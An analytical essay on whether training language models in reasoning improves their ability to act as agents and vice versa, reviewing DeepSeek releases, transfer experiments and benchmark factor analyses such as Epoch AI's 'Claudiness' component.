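Zhu and colleagues tested whether the weaker agents could find the facts but gave up too soon. They told Kimi K2 and two of Meta's Llama 4 models to continue whenever the models tried to stop. The extra searching raised accuracy only marginally, so the weakness must have been largely in where the models looked.

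The researchers sorted the documents into 250 groups by topic and recorded which group each search came closest to. If an agent searches among grocery receipts, then fruit counts, then fruit counts again, then grocery receipts, the last search is a revisit because the agent has returned to a group it had left, and its revisit ratio is one in four. Across models, accuracy correlated strongly with this ratio and only weakly with the share of searches in new groups. Models that spent more of their steps in the same group did worse.

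Part of that correlation is automatic. A model that searches once can't revisit anything, so a high ratio partly reflects a longer search. A second experiment makes the finding more convincing. The researchers gave four models a "revisit" tool that worked like the ordinary search, except that the instructions told the model to use it to return to earlier queries. They tried several such tools, and in most cases these worked at least as well as telling the model to think more. Accuracy also tended to rise most where the revisit ratio did. This suggests that the models already had some of the missing skill and used it when the instructions changed.

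Good reasoning often involves going back, as when a model solving a hard equation returns to an earlier line after a later one fails. In *GSM-Agent*, many models that could reason through a problem when all of it was on the page did not go back in a similar way when the facts were in a database. This counts against the idea that good reasoning habits automatically carry over to acting, although the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. The two best models, o3 and GPT-5, were strong reasoners that had also been trained to use tools. R1 would have been more informative, but Zhu and colleagues left it out because it used a different format for tool requests.

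### What DeepSeek did next

DeepSeek soon began to train its models to act. It introduced V3.1 in August 2025 as "our first step toward the agent era" and credited post-training with better tool use and better results on tasks with many steps. V3.1 can work with or without a long chain of thought. In mathematics it was almost level with the latest version of R1, at 88.4% against 87.5% on the AIME 2025 competition, according to *DeepSeek-V3.1 Released*. As agents the two were far apart, even though V3.1 took the tests below without thinking. CometAPI, a company that sells access to models, reproduces DeepSeek's figures:

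| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| V3, March 2025 version | 45.4% | 13.3% |
| R1, May 2025 version | 44.6% | 5.7% |
| V3.1 without thinking | 66.0% | 31.3% |

Terminal-Bench consists of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The first two rows repeat METR's comparison using newer versions of the same models, but this time the developer, DeepSeek, ran the tests. R1 was no better than V3 at repairing software and clearly worse at the command line. V3.1 then improved greatly on both without a comparable advance in mathematics. We can't attribute all of this improvement to agentic training, because DeepSeek had also trained the base model on another 840 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process).

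The next major release, V3.2, came in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on about 85,000 agentic tasks. Roughly 50,000 involved searching the web and 25,000 repairing software. Another 4,417 were set in 1,827 artificial environments that an AI agent had built. In one of these tasks, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, on a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. A good plan is hard to find but easy for a program to check.

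Before this training could start, DeepSeek needed examples that combined reasoning with tool use, but it had only examples of each without the other. So it wrote a prompt that told the model to call tools in the middle of its reasoning. The model did this only occasionally and not very robustly, but reinforcement learning could then reward the successes.

The models had the ability in the sense that a prompt could sometimes produce it, but they used it reliably only after large-scale training. If autonomy were latent, a good prompt or a modest number of examples should have been nearly enough.

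DeepSeek also changed when the model discards its reasoning. R1 discarded it whenever a new message arrived, so when used as an agent, it had to think through the entire problem again after every tool request. V3.2 keeps its reasoning while tool results come in and discards it only when the user writes again. V4, released in 2026, keeps it throughout any conversation that involves tools. Some of R1's weakness as an agent may therefore have come from this rule rather than from a poor ability to choose actions.

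In one experiment in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek switched off long reasoning in an early version of the model and gave it reinforcement learning only on tasks in artificial environments. The model improved substantially on three tests of tool use. An earlier DeepSeek model, whose agentic reinforcement learning had covered only programming and search, showed no such improvement. Agentic training can evidently help without more training in long reasoning, but the benefit depends on which tasks the model trains on. But the early version had already learned from examples produced by DeepSeek's specialist models, so the experiment doesn't show what agentic training would do for a model that reasons badly.

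DeepSeek began building V4 by training reasoning and acting separately. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company first trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and agentic work, each with its own examples and reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to learn from more than ten of these specialists. The company also introduced a new format for tool requests, which reduced the kind of errors R1 had made.

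The scores of the larger model, V4-Pro, with thinking off and at its maximum show how little its agentic performance now depends on a long chain of thought:

| Test | Thinking off | Maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (mathematics contest) | 31.7% | 95.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6% | 80.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.1% | 67.9% |

Thinking tripled V4-Pro's mathematics score but added only seven to nine points to the other two scores. The comparison is slightly uneven, because with thinking off the model had room for only about 8,000 tokens on the mathematics problems, while an agentic task allowed up to 500 steps. Claude Opus 4 had shown a similar pattern a year earlier.

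Leading models no longer show the failures that METR saw in R1. Developers routinely train them to use tools, and V4-Pro completes most of the tasks on tests where R1 completed fewer than half or, on some, hardly any. Because this training is routine, strong reasoning models without agentic training are now hard to find. The nearest recent case is V3.2-Speciale, a variant of V3.2 that DeepSeek trained only on reasoning data and that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Testing it as an agent against the ordinary V3.2 would repeat the comparison of R1 and V3 at a much higher level of reasoning. DeepSeek (2025) did not allow tool requests in its temporary service for Speciale, but it published the model's weights, so the comparison is still possible.

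## Does training in reasoning improve acting, and does training in acting improve reasoning?

When two finished models differ, as R1 and V3 did, it is hard to know what else their developers changed. A cleaner method is to train one model further on a single kind of task and test it on others, which researchers have done for both reasoning and acting. Training in mathematics makes models better at other hard questions, but there is little sign that it improves their acting. Training in acting leaves their reasoning roughly unchanged. Narrow training in one kind of acting helps only slightly with other kinds, though varied training perhaps helps considerably more.

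### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion weights, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating long chains of thought in which a larger model had reached the right answer.

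To compare the copies they defined a Transferability Index. For each test they took the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the score before training, and they averaged these gains within each group of tests. The index is then:

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other tests / average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 100 means the model improved by the same proportion elsewhere as in mathematics. Zero means it didn't improve elsewhere, and a negative index means it got worse there.

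| Test | Before training | After imitating solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Tests that need little reasoning (average of four) | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

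The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved in every row. Its average score over science, programming, medicine and planning rose from 30.2% to 51.0% (the paper prints 60.0%, but the four scores don't average to that). The copy trained by imitation got worse at programming and much worse at simple tasks such as following instructions. The ICLR 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts instead of text that another model wrote. On-policy training transferred better whether the model learned from rewards or from supervised examples.

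The planning score, which rose sixfold, comes from ACPBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about plans, such as which action is possible in a given situation. The model never takes an action or sees a result, so the increase doesn't show that it got better at acting.

Better reasoning probably didn't cause most of that jump either. Huan and colleagues trained a third copy on solutions written without a long chain of thought. Its mathematics average rose only from 27.7% to 32.3%, yet it got the highest planning score, 69.3%. The base model's original planning score, 10.7%, is lower than guessing would usually get on a multiple-choice test. Most likely the base model was not answering in the required format, and any fine-tuning fixed this.

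ACPBench dominates the index. Calculated from the scores, the index for the four reasoning tests is about 84 for reinforcement learning and 86 for imitation, although the paper prints 79.6 and 68.6. Without ACPBench, the calculated values fall to about 15 and 0. The third copy has an index of about 742 because it learned so little mathematics that the formula divides by a very small number. The individual scores are a better guide. They show that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with science and programming questions, but not whether it helped with acting.

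Other experiments of this kind have the same gap. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, examined a 32-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on 817 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. Its scores rose by about a tenth on GPQA and slightly more on a test of logic. It also wrote longer answers in other subjects after the training, and Zhou and colleagues think this explains the gains. Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Barriers*, found that gains from reinforcement learning in one domain carried over inconsistently to others, and could vanish where the new problems called for a different pattern of reasoning.

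### Mathematics with a tool

*rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing acting. The team at Microsoft Research trained a model of the same size to solve mathematics problems using Python programs. In a small version of an agent's loop, the model writes a program, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next, for up to 10 rounds in the early stages of training and 15 in the last.

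The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to follow instructions and to format its tool requests, without teaching it to reason at length. They then gave it 510 steps of reinforcement learning on 42,000 mathematics problems, which took a week on 64 chips. Its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 3.3% to 80.6%.

The model picked up some habits that would be useful to any agent. For example, in one grid-colouring problem, its program returned 24 valid colourings. Before giving this answer, the model checked that the program had covered both conditions in the problem.

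When the reward depended only on the final answer, the share of faulty tool requests in the model's successful attempts stopped falling at about 10%, because each success also reinforced the faulty requests it contained. Shang and colleagues therefore generated more attempts than they needed and trained on the cleanest successful ones and a random selection of the failures. The share of faulty requests then continued to fall.

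After this practice, the model was much better at science questions but no better at using other tools. Its score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 42.1% to 60.9%, though its training had included no science. Its score on BFCL v3, which tests whether a model requests the right tools with the right inputs, fell from 63.1% to 60.8%. Its scores for following instructions and for general conversation barely changed.

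A drop of two points in a single training run may be chance, and BFCL v3 is a poor proxy for a day's work in a code repository. But the score could have risen well above 63%. If better reasoning were enough to produce autonomy, a model that improved this much at mathematics and science should have improved at least a little at tool use. The result also counts against the idea that any practice in a loop builds a general skill with tools.

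### From household chores to science questions

The reverse experiment trains a model to act and then tests its reasoning with an exam. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands such as "take cloth 1 from countertop 1". For each step in recordings of an expert agent doing chores, they paired the expert's action with a different one that the model had proposed. They then showed the model the two actions in random order and asked which was better. The model could reason in any way, and it earned its main reward for choosing the expert's action.

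They trained Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 of these pairs and compared it with copies trained in more ordinary ways:

| Training on household tasks | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 51.5% |
| Imitating the expert's actions | 87.0% | 44.6% |
| Imitation, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 52.4% |
| Choosing between two actions | 87.7% | 53.4% |

The paper presents the last row as evidence that training in acting can improve general reasoning. But the gains are only about four more right answers on each test, one with 500 questions and the other with 198, and repeated runs of the original model vary by about as much. A safer conclusion is that this training did not harm reasoning.

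Imitation did lower the model's score on the science questions, by seven points. The researchers' explanation is that the expert's recordings consist of short actions with hardly any reasoning, so a model that imitates them can lose some of its tendency to reason carefully. On one physics problem, the imitating model wrote 38,000 characters of unfocused reasoning and then guessed wrong, while the model that had learned to choose between actions got the right answer in fewer than 11,000.

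In another test, which bears more directly on whether acting is just applied reasoning, the researchers gave the models 400 new pairs of household actions. The original model chose the expert's action 45% of the time, and the trained model 86.5%. When the researchers prevented the trained model from writing out its reasoning first, it still chose correctly 80.75% of the time, so it could use most of what it had learned about good actions without a chain of thought. Reasoning made no real difference to the original model's choices.

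*MARO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result from a very different environment. Playing murder-mystery games, in which the characters question one another and vote on who did it, also improved the models' mathematics. Complex games helped more than simple ones. But a murder mystery is largely a reasoning puzzle, so this is weaker evidence about acting than a gain from household chores would be.

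### From one simulated world to another

If autonomy is a single general ability, a model that learns to act in one place should act better everywhere. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested this with five environments: an online shop (WebShop), a search engine (SearchQA), a game of crafting items (TextCraft), the ALFWorld household, and a grid world that the agent has to navigate (BabyAI). They trained a model by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested it in all five. For a model with 7 billion weights, the scores changed by this many points:

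| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+58** | +2 | +7 | −2 | +12 |
| SearchQA | +18 | **+15** | +2 | −10 | +13 |
| TextCraft | +10 | +1 | **+47** | +5 | +11 |
| ALFWorld | +6 | −2 | +3 | **+65** | +6 |
| BabyAI | −18 | −2 | +6 | +2 | **+22** |

The model gained an average of 41 points in the environment where it had trained and about 3 points in other environments. Fifteen of the twenty changes in other environments were improvements, so some of the benefit carried over, but the effect was small and unreliable. For example, training in the grid world cut the success rate at shopping from 29% to 10%.

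Learning transferred easily within a single environment. Training the same model only on easy shopping tasks raised its success on hard ones from 17% to 77%. Most of what it learned must have been about the shop, such as which commands work and how the pages look. Xi and colleagues found weaker transfer to environments that required different background knowledge or had different observations and commands. They also trained a model in one environment after another, and it forgot little of the earlier ones, so one model can hold several of these narrow skills.

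In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that training a model in one environment often made it worse in others. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target. In one experiment, the model's success rate at shopping in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0% after it trained on Sokoban. The researchers had taught it to shop in a short burst of training just beforehand, so the new skill may have been easy to lose. But when they started with a more broadly prepared model, training it in any one environment still lowered its success rate in each of the other three, usually by 2 to 8 points.

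Training in the puzzle and the science laboratory damaged other skills least, and training in the household damaged them most, even though household chores resemble real work more closely than the puzzle's box-pushing does. Liu, Guan and colleagues noticed that the less damaging environments required longer plans and gave the model more text to read at each step. With only four environments, they could not be sure that these differences were the reason.

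They tested the second factor directly by adding irrelevant details to what the model saw, such as the wall being blue. When Sokoban training included these details, success at shopping fell to 24.8%, rather than to 15.0% without them. A model that always sees descriptions in the same form can learn to depend on that form. Adding irrelevant details gives it practice at picking out the relevant facts, which it also needs to do in other tasks.

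Reasoning step by step during training and testing also helped the model keep more of its ability in environments other than the one where it trained, though it did not always improve performance in the training environment. Reasoning may therefore make acting skills more transferable even when it doesn't improve them much.

### From office work to software

The best evidence for a general ability to act comes from Surge AI, which makes and sells RL environments. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which is about ten times the size of the models in the other experiments, on 363 office tasks. The tasks fell into 27 categories, including spreadsheets, web research and scheduling, and none involved software engineering. In a typical task from the same collection, the agent reads four reports on a library's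 deliveries, damaged books, donations and removals, compares them with the catalogue, and writes a sorted list of what to add and delete. A successful attempt usually takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

The original model was too weak to start with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. In a post about training the same model, Surge AI reports that it succeeded at least once in four attempts on only 16.8% of tasks. To fix this, the researchers first had the model imitate 3,000 good trajectories by Kimi K2.6, another company's model. During reinforcement learning, they then gave partial credit for each requirement the agent met, which raised the share of tasks with some reward to 82.7%.

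The trained model did better at software as well as office work:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| BFCL-V4 (requesting tools correctly) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The gain of 5.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro is about 42 of its 731 tasks. The model solved 77 tasks that it had previously failed, so it must also have failed about 35 that it had previously solved. A split of 77 to 35 is too uneven to be random variation in which tasks the model solves.

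Ritchie and colleagues explain the transfer with a capability they call goal-directed execution, which they divide into four behaviours. They illustrate each by comparing the two models on the same task:

- **Goal formation** is turning the overall goal into the right next target. One task was to calculate how often clicks on a homepage led to visits to a store. The original model divided clicks by visits, got rates above 100%, remarked that this was strange and carried on. The trained model divided visits by clicks.
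- **State construction** is gathering the facts that the task needs and keeping them. The original model found formulas in a spreadsheet where it expected numbers, and discarded those entries. The trained model reopened the file in a way that showed the calculated values.
- **Goal stability** is holding on to the overall requirements during a difficult subtask. Every course in a student's schedule had to be at second-year level. The original model correctly ruled out one course for this reason, then added that same course later while repairing an overloaded semester.
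- **Verification** is checking that the work has really achieved its goal. After rewriting part of a program, the original model checked that the new functions existed, but not whether other files still relied on the old ones. The trained model searched for those files and updated them.

The researchers picked these examples from tasks that only the trained model had solved, and devised the four categories while reading them. The examples illustrate the idea but can't show how often each behaviour improved. Counts across all 731 software tasks are more persuasive. The share of attempts in which the agent ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The agent also reread less of what it had already seen, and the average length of the code it added fell from 416 lines to 112. Practice with spreadsheets could hardly have taught the model facts about these particular programs, so it must have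 changed how the model approaches its work.

It is less certain how far this supports a general ability. The result comes from one training run of one model, and another run might give a larger or smaller gain. Ritchie and colleagues also did not train a copy of the model on an equal amount of software work. Such a copy might have gained 6 points on SWE-Bench Pro or 20, so we can't tell how much of the skill is general.

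Office work and software work may also be more alike than they sound. Surge AI's post lists the terminal, where programmers type commands, among the tools in its collection. The post also calls the collection "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", so the gain on the Toolathlon test probably reflects less transfer to a different kind of task than the gain in software does.

Some of the improvement could come from Kimi K2.6, because the model may have learned habits such as checking the result from Kimi's trajectories. Reinforcement learning also contributed. In the library task, both the original model and the one that had only imitated Kimi collected the right evidence but never wrote the list. After reinforcement learning, the model completed the task. But the paper doesn't compare these stages on software, where the comparison would matter most.

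Surge AI also has a commercial interest in the result, because an environment is worth more to a buyer if it improves a model at other kinds of work. The paper openly states most of its limitations, but a replication by someone who doesn't sell environments would be very valuable.

### One general ability or many narrow ones?

The experiments suggest that much of what a model learns from acting is specific to the training environment, which would explain why Xi and colleagues found gains of 41 points in that environment and 3 elsewhere. A smaller part consists of working habits that are useful almost anywhere, such as testing a change before calling it finished. In Surge AI's experiment, the gain on software tasks was about a third of the gain on office tasks, though points on different tests are not strictly comparable.

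The variety of training tasks is a plausible reason for the difference. In a single simulated shop, the commands and pages never change, so a model can succeed by learning them. Across 27 categories of office work, a trick for one spreadsheet program helps with only a few tasks, while checking the result helps with nearly all of them. DeepSeek's experience with many artificial environments also supports this explanation. Model size could matter too. Surge AI's model was both much larger than the others and trained on more varied tasks, so its result could be due to either or both.

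It is harder to tell whether the general part is new or latent. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that training made the model apply what it already knew more reliably. The training was small for a model of this size, with 363 tasks and 3,000 example trajectories, which is roughly what one would expect if the ability were latent. But the trained model still failed nearly three-quarters of the software tasks, so if it had a large latent ability, this training did not bring out much of it. Repeating the run with a tenth of the tasks and with ten times as many would help show whether the ability was latent, since gains from a latent ability should soon level off.

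The best test would train three copies of one large model equally, one in mathematics, one in office work and one in software repair, then compare them on long tasks of every kind. No one has yet done this: existing experiments on mathematics training test only exam questions and short tool requests, and those on training in acting mostly use small models in simple text environments. These experiments are good evidence that reasoning and acting can be trained somewhat separately in such models, but they can't show how separate the two remain in the largest models or in tasks done on a screen.

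## Do benchmark scores show one general ability or a separate ability to act?

Outsiders can compare the largest models' scores on dozens of benchmarks, but they can't retrain the models to see which skills transfer. If acting is mostly applied reasoning, a model that scores higher than others in mathematics and science should usually score higher on agentic tasks too. This is largely what happens, though the scores also contain a weaker sign of a separate ability to act. The scores can't show whether better reasoning produces better acting, because companies usually train their models in both.

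### How statistics can reveal a shared ability

Suppose five models take four tests, two of reasoning and two of acting, with these invented scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Software repair | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 37% | 33% | 27% | 23% |
| B | 29% | 31% | 49% | 51% |
| C | 48% | 52% | 48% | 52% |
| D | 69% | 71% | 49% | 51% |
| E | 67% | 63% | 77% | 73% |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (not at all) to −1 (in opposite directions). Mathematics and science correlate at 0.98 here, and so do software repair and office tasks. Mathematics and software repair correlate at only 0.60, mainly because B is better at acting than at reasoning, while D is the reverse. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so it is exactly 1 for mathematics and science, which put the five models in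 the same order.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, the usual measure of how much the models differ. In this table, that sum gives all four tests the same weight, so it ranks the models by their average score, from 30% for A to 70% for E. This first component captures 79% of the variance. The second component captures as much of the rest as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first. It gives positive weights to the two acting tests and negative weights to the two reasoning tests, which puts B at one end and D at the other. It captures 20% of the variance, and the last 1% is noise.

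Factor analysis is similar, but it assumes that part of every score has nothing to do with the other tests:

score = loading × common ability + part specific to this test

If the scores and the common ability are on a standard scale, the loading is the correlation between the test and that ability. The square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the ability explains. To decide how many components or factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which compares them with those found in a same-sized table of random numbers.

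Two correlated abilities can produce a large first component, just as a single ability can. The invented table contains two abilities with a correlation of 0.6. If two abilities correlate at r and equally many tests measure each one without error, the first component captures (1 + r)/2 of the variance. For r = 0.6 that is 80%, which the noise in the table lowers to 79%. Even a correlation of 0.5 would give 75%.

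### The evidence for one ability

Models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with medians of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Its note on methods gives the number of benchmarks as 15 and reverses the last two figures, probably by mistake.) So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test. But the categories are mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with no separate category for agentic tests, so the comparison can't show how well reasoning scores predict a model's ability to act.

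This agreement was Epoch AI's reason for creating the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. The index puts models' capability and benchmarks' difficulty on one scale, and a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between the two. The median correlation between the index and an individual benchmark is 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. Some of this correlation is automatic, because the index is calculated from the same benchmarks.

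Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, which combined 39 benchmarks at the time. The first component captures about half the variance, and its weights are all positive and fairly even. The science test GPQA Diamond has a weight of 0.30, and the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified has a weight of 0.23. Models with higher general ability therefore tend to score higher on both kinds of test.

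*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a similar result in a factor analysis of a different set of scores, from 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Both agentic tests loaded strongly on this factor, with loadings of 0.83 for Terminal-Bench, a command-line test, and 0.82 for τ-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, had a lower loading of 0.77.

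If acting had little to do with reasoning, these two loadings should have been much lower. But a separate ability could still exist. A loading of 0.83 means that the common factor explains about 70% of the variance on Terminal-Bench. The other 30% could come from chance, skills specific to the command line, or an ability to act that other agentic tests also require. Factor analysis needs several tests of an ability to detect it reliably, and only two of these ten were agentic.

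### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's data included more agentic tests, and the analysis found a possible second component. These seven benchmarks have the largest weights:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | computer use | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | computer use | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | builds factories in a game | 0.33 |
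| FrontierMath Tier 4 | extremely hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | predicts simple physics from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

Epoch AI's analyst first read this component as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" A colleague instead looked at which models scored high on it and noticed that they were Claude models. The five highest-scoring models were all from Anthropic, ranging from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

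The five models that score lowest on this component include the reasoning models GPT-5 and o4-mini, but also versions of GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, so the component doesn't just reflect reasoning training. Because it is uncorrelated with general capability, it measures whether a model acts better or worse than its general level would suggest, and GPT-5's low score doesn't mean it is a poor agent.

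Mathematics is a minor part of the contrast. The squares of a component's weights add up to 1, so each square can serve as that benchmark's share of the component. The four agentic tests account for 54%, the two visual tests for 20%, and FrontierMath for only 7%. If the component separated acting from reasoning, mathematics and science should have most of the negative weight. Poor vision doesn't fully explain the contrast either, because computer use requires reading screenshots but has a positive weight.

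The component is also small. Parallel analysis shows that it is about as large as random data would produce, and the components after it look like noise. Many models were missing scores on some tests, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the nearest available data. These estimates may have blurred or exaggerated such a faint pattern.

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs apparently unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. The scores would have a large general component in either world. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional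 at advanced mathematics at the time. It considers the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data to be stronger evidence.

Agents from different companies also have different working styles. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 28,000 trajectories from 80 models in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They call a model "planful" if it writes out its next action at almost every step. Some recent Claude models were among the most planful, and nearly all of OpenAI's were below average. Planfulness had a correlation of 0.38 with success, while analysing each result before acting had almost no correlation with it (0.06).

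Newer models plan more, but they are also better at most things, so planning may have contributed little to their success. The results therefore don't establish that planning makes a good agent and extra analysis doesn't. OpenAI also keeps its models' full chains of thought private, so some of their planning may be missing from the trajectories.

### Four abilities instead of one

A statistical model from September 2026 extends the Epoch index to four abilities and includes people as well as AI models, from average adults to committees of experts. Each test-taker has abilities θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty b, a score c that one could get by guessing, and a weight w for each ability:

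expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − b)))

Only the weighted sum of the abilities matters, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The four abilities found correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic tasks, and older question-answering tests. The agentic ability depends most on benchmarks made of long tasks, such as the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro. The model predicted held-out scores far better with four abilities than with one.

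The four-ability result is weaker evidence for a separate ability to act than it appears. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, or about six per test-taker, and repeated runs at first produced different sets of four abilities. The results became consistent only after the statistical model included assumptions about which groups of people are more capable and about new releases improving on old ones. Including people in the data also makes a single ability fit worse, because most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science very hard, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. No single ranking can fit both. Separate abilities can also rise together, so finding a separate ability to act doesn't show that a company could improve one ability without the others.

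### Predicting an agent's score from exam questions

Two attempts to test the link directly used scores on ordinary questions to predict scores on agentic tasks, and they reached opposite results.

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found that exam scores predicted agentic scores poorly. It compared published results for a dozen models, using each model's base version for the exams and its post-trained version for the agentic tasks. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but their scores spanned 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, yet it repaired software about as well as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, which scored above 92. Most of the correlations between exams and agentic tests were weak, and more than half were negative.

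GLM-4.5 was near the top on all the agentic tests, from software repair to customer service. That would make sense if acting is a distinct ability that carries over between kinds of task, or if GLM-4.5's developer had trained it on each kind.

Qin and colleagues then wrote their own questions from successful trajectories. In one type, a base model reads the first part of a software repair and chooses the next step. The right choice might be to rerun a script to check whether the bug is gone, while the wrong ones are steps that belong later. The base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

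This suggests that a test can measure part of the ability to act without having the model act. A base model that recognises a sensible next step tends to become a better agent after post-training. That ability may not have come from general reasoning, since some developers had already included agentic data in pre-training. The comparison with ordinary exams is also uneven, because several models in the original comparison had no public base version and so could not be tested on the new questions.

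In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) had much more success predicting agentic scores from ordinary questions. They started with 14 recent models and 44,238 questions from 19 non-agentic benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming, planning and vision. For each agentic benchmark, their method selects the 100 questions most useful for predicting models' scores on it. Some are selected because models' results on them closely follow their agentic scores. Others must also capture broad differences between the models across the whole collection. A regression then predicts a model's agentic score from its answers to these questions.

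To test the method fairly, they left out one model, chose the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13, and then predicted the missing model's score. They repeated this for all 14:

| Agentic benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research on the web) | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
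| SWE-bench Multimodal (repair with images) | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

This is a good forecast, given that it costs less than 1% as much as running the agents. It was worst at ranking models on SWE-bench Verified, even though its average error was smallest there. This can happen when models' scores are so close that an error of two points changes their order. The method accounts for chance in the agentic scores by repeatedly resampling the tasks. Without that step, the rank correlation on SWE-bench Verified fell to 0.39.

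SWE-bench Verified involves only text, but 63 of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on it come from two visual benchmarks, one of puzzles and one of web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the leading models sharply, while most of the models can already answer the programming questions. A visual puzzle can therefore predict how well a model repairs software without requiring any of the same skills, perhaps because the companies that train the best programming agents also train the models with the best vision.

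Chance probably plays a part too. With 13 models, an unrelated question has about a one in a thousand chance of showing a correlation stronger than 0.8, positive or negative, so about 44 of 44,238 unrelated questions would show one. Testing on a model not used to select the questions shows whether the forecast works despite this, but it doesn't show that the chosen questions are a reliable guide to the skills agents need.

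The successful forecasts also don't show that reasoning alone is enough. The "non-agentic" benchmarks include tests of requesting tools and debugging programs, and agentic training is likely to improve scores on both. All 14 models also came from developers that were training models to act at the time. Song and colleagues warn that forecast errors may grow for a model trained in a substantially different way, and a strong reasoner with no agentic training would fit that description.

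### Which findings survive

Correlations between benchmarks depend heavily on when the models came out. Suppose four models from 2023 average 20% on both a reasoning test and an acting test, and four from 2026 average 80% on both. In each group, one model scores 10 points above the group's average on both tests, one scores 10 points below on both, one scores 10 above on reasoning and 10 below on acting, and one does the reverse. The correlation between reasoning and acting scores is 0 within each group but 0.9 across all eight models.

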